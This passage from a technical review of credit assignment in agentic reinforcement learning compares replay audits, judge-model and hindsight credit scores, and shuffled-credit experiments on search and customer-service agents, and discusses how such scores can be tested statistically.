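| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
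| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

Pearson correlation depends on the sizes of the effects, so it can be high if both banks detect the same few large ones. Spearman correlation uses only the rank order, so steps with almost no effect count as much as the others. If 12 of the 172 steps had large effects and the other 160 had none, both banks would detect the 12, but their rankings of the other 160 would be unrelated.

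Only 3 of the 172 effects in the second bank clearly differed from zero, even with 16 continuations per action. The two banks agreed better on steps within a single run. Of 258 pairs of steps from the same run, 108 were tied in at least one bank, and the banks ranked 103 of the other 150 in the same order.

Misordering steps with small effects does little harm in training, because those steps should get little credit whatever their rank. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses replay to check whether a judge ranked the steps correctly.

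Zhang compared two credit scores with replay in this way, using an earlier set with only three continuations per action. With so few, the replay results were noisy enough that even perfect scores would not have matched them exactly. For the first score, a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated each step −1, 0 or 1. The typical rank correlation between these ratings and replay within a run was 0.114, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.168. The correlation is small but, by Zhang's test, unlikely to be due to chance.

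The second was a hindsight score adapted from HCAPO. Its correlation was 0.019, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.081, so the test didn't show whether the score contains any information about what a step caused. The test also didn't show that the judge is better than the hindsight score, because Zhang did not test the difference between them and the two figures come from different sets of runs.

The judge's ratings could also correlate with replay even if the judge can't tell a good action from a bad one in a given situation. This would happen if it tends to give higher ratings to certain kinds of action, or to steps at a certain stage of the task, and those steps happen to matter more. The test doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that any rating in a run could equally well have gone to any other step. When Zhang compared each score with a single shuffled copy of itself, it was unclear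 whether either score did better than its copy.

### Using credit to repair a failed run

Credit scores could be useful for repairing failures even if they rank most steps badly. Zhang tested this on 30 failed runs:

1. The credit score picks one of four positions in the run, the one with the lowest credit.
2. The first replay bank picks the alternative action that led to success most often at that position.
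3. The second bank measures how often that alternative succeeds.

Using separate banks for the last two steps is important because the alternative with the most successes in the first bank was probably a bit lucky there, so its success rate in that bank would be too high on average.

At the positions picked by the hindsight score, trying the new action led to success 8.54 percentage points more often than rerunning the original action. The 95% interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from 0.6 to 20.6 points. Rerunning the original action is a fairer comparison than the original failure, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try with the same action.

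But this gain could come from trying four alternatives and keeping the best, which might work at any position. To test this, Zhang also picked positions at random and chose the new action there in the same way. Compared with these random positions, the gain was 3.33 points larger at positions picked by the hindsight score (interval −2.1 to 13.3) and 3.54 points larger at those picked by the judge (interval 0 to 9.0). Both scores may help find the right place to intervene, but 30 failures are too few to tell.

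Picking the action with the lowest probability under the agent's own policy did exactly as well as the hindsight score, which suggests that much of what the hindsight score contributed was already available from the agent's own uncertainty. The two methods selected the same position in 23 of the 30 runs, so this result is not an independent confirmation.

The same question arises for training methods that use a judge to decide where to replay. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PROVER, in which a judge picks part of a run and that part's credit is computed from new continuations that start there. This is safer than using the judge's opinion as the credit, because a poor pick mostly wastes replays. However, PROVER saves computation only if the judge picks better places than random selection would.

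### Putting credit on the wrong search

Another way to test credit assignment is to deliberately give credit to the wrong steps. If training then works just as well, the original placement can't have been what helped. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* with Qwen3-4B, which they trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia.

They wrote 14,000 training questions with known subquestions and supporting passages, and compared two kinds of credit. *Evidence coverage* credits a search for finding all the passages needed to answer another subquestion. *Answer match* credits the first search whose results contain the final answer. Both methods compare each search with those at the same point in other attempts at the same question, such as all the second searches. They add this credit to the outcome credit only for the words of the search query.

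In the shuffled version, the researchers exchanged these credits at random among the attempts. A second search in one attempt might get the credit that a second search in another attempt had earned. The amounts stayed the same, and every attempt kept its outcome credit. The table shows the average F1 between the agent's answers and the correct ones over seven benchmarks, on a scale of 100:

| Step credit added to the outcome credit | Evidence coverage | Answer match |
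|---|---|---|
| None | 51.25 | 51.25 |
| Shuffled among attempts | 52.22 | 50.39 |
| Placed on the search that earned it | 54.34 | 53.51 |

Correct placement therefore added 2.12 points to evidence coverage and 3.12 to answer match. The gains were largest on questions that require several linked facts (3.73 and 4.75 points) and much smaller on simpler questions (0.39 and 1.35).

Shuffled coverage credit still beat training on the outcome alone by 0.97 points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage credit still helps somewhat when it goes to the wrong searches, but it is hard to see how. Each search's credit is relative to its group's average, so the credits in a group sum to about zero, apart from an adjustment for the length of the tool call. Randomly shuffled credit therefore averages about zero for every search, whether or not the search was useful, and should add little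 except noise.

The shuffled answer-match credit did 0.86 points worse than outcome-only training. Two changes of nearly the same size in opposite directions would be unsurprising if results vary by about a point between training runs, but the researchers don't report that variation. The gains from correct placement are two to three times as large, so they are less likely to be chance.

The experiment shows that credit should go to the search that found the supporting passage, but not that this credit measures the search's causal effect. Finding such a passage correlates with success, and some of the passages may have contained nothing new to the agent. The trained agent retrieved more of the evidence, raising average coverage on a separate set of questions from 27.5% to 32.0%. At a given level of coverage, its answers were about as good as before, so it seems to have improved at finding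 evidence but not at using it.

### When the wrong step does just as well

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, ran a similar test and got nearly the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-14B on customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, such as exchanging an item in an online order. At the end of a task, a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the shop's database.

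All the versions learned from the same recorded attempts and made a single update to the model. This rules out the possibility that one version did better because it had collected better data, but it leaves open what would happen over longer training. The scores below are the average share of the required database changes that the agent got right on new tasks:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
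| Pass-or-fail reward, same credit for every turn | 0.484 |
| Partial-progress reward, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial-progress reward, credit on the turns that changed the database correctly | 0.510 |
| Partial-progress reward, credit on random turns | 0.513 |

Crediting random turns worked as well as crediting turns with visible progress, and both did worse than giving every turn the same credit. The random version had four repeats and the others had five; on the same four, crediting progress scored 0.499. The interval for the difference between crediting random turns and crediting progress is wide, from −0.07 to 0.10, so the result doesn't rule out a useful benefit from picking the right turns. A second benchmark, BFCL, showed the same pattern with a narrower interval of about ±0.03.

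The explanation is similar to the one for step F in the order-value run. To exchange an item, the agent first has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product, and these lookups don't change the database. In 98% of the attempts, all the visible progress came from a single turn, usually the final change to the database, although success took five to eight tool calls. Concentrating the credit on that turn gives the lookups none, and moving it to a random turn still leaves most of the necessary steps without credit.

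In the τ²-bench test, giving every turn full credit also increased the total credit. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues held the total fixed in a test with another model, ToolACE-2-8B. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate on BFCL by 4.8 percentage points compared with spreading it over every turn. Spreading it over about three turns lowered the rate by 1.7 points, and spreading it over all the tool calls made no clear difference. So the number of turns that receive credit matters, although a larger total also helped.

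Finding the right steps may still be useful, because the method in the main experiment found them poorly, recognising only steps that changed the database. A credit score that also identified the necessary lookups would spread credit over most of the chain and might do better than treating every turn alike. Zhou and colleagues tried crediting lookups that a known solution required and saw no reliable benefit, but they trained and tested those versions separately, with only four repeats.

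The two shuffling experiments also changed credit in different ways. Huang and colleagues left the outcome credit on every step and added credit for searches. They also had annotations that could identify useful searches early in a run. Zhou and colleagues moved the outcome credit between steps, using information that pointed almost entirely to the last step. The results suggest that adding well-placed credit is safer than taking credit away from steps whose contribution isn't visible.

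### Whether better training means better credit

Most papers on step credit support their method by showing that the trained agent succeeds more often. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but the improvement could come from something other than finding the right steps. A method may have access to a reference solution that the baseline lacks, as MatchTIR did. It may also make larger updates, favour shorter runs, or encourage more tool use. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that any claim about finding the right steps include a comparison with a shuffled version that concentrates the credit just as much.

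Zhang notes that a score doesn't have to rank the steps correctly to be useful for learning, because adding a baseline to the credit of every action available at a step can change the ranking without changing the expected update. Suppose the exact credits in the order-value run are 0.25 for F, 0.1 for C and 0 for P. Adding 1 to the credit of every action the agent could have taken when it chose P leaves the expected update unchanged but gives P the highest credit in the run.

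HCAPO may be an example of training gains without clear evidence of correct credit. Its developers reported large gains on ALFWorld, but in Zhang's audit on the same benchmark, an adapted version of its score showed no clear relation to replay results. These findings are compatible because the audit changed the score and used an agent that had not been trained with HCAPO. Three continuations per action may also have been too few to detect a real relation.

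Zhang also tried to measure the effect of hindsight on training directly, by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent for six more updates. Both copies received the same kind of credit, but the scorer for one could not see the outcome. Both started with 77 successes on 128 tasks. The copy with hindsight led 72 to 70 after three updates and trailed 70 to 72 after six. The agents had little to learn from, because the attempts by the copy with hindsight received different rewards in only 7 of 96 groups.

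Unbiased credit can also be too noisy to improve training, as in Meng and colleagues' artificial test of PCCC-RL. Tests like that one, or Shah's test of Causal Agent Replay, can show that an estimator works as intended, but not that it will have enough replays to work on a long run by a real agent.

It should still be possible to test a score without measuring every step precisely. A researcher could take 500 steps with high credit and 500 with low credit, from many different runs, and replay each of them once against an alternative. If the agent succeeds about half of the time, the variance of one comparison is about 0.5, so the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of

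$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{500} + \frac{0.5}{500}} \approx 0.045$$

A total of 1,000 comparisons is enough to detect a difference of 0.1 in the average effect between the two groups of steps. Measuring each step separately to the standard used earlier would take 134 comparisons per step. To check that a score does more than identify important kinds of step, the researcher would also have to match the two groups by type of action and position in the run.
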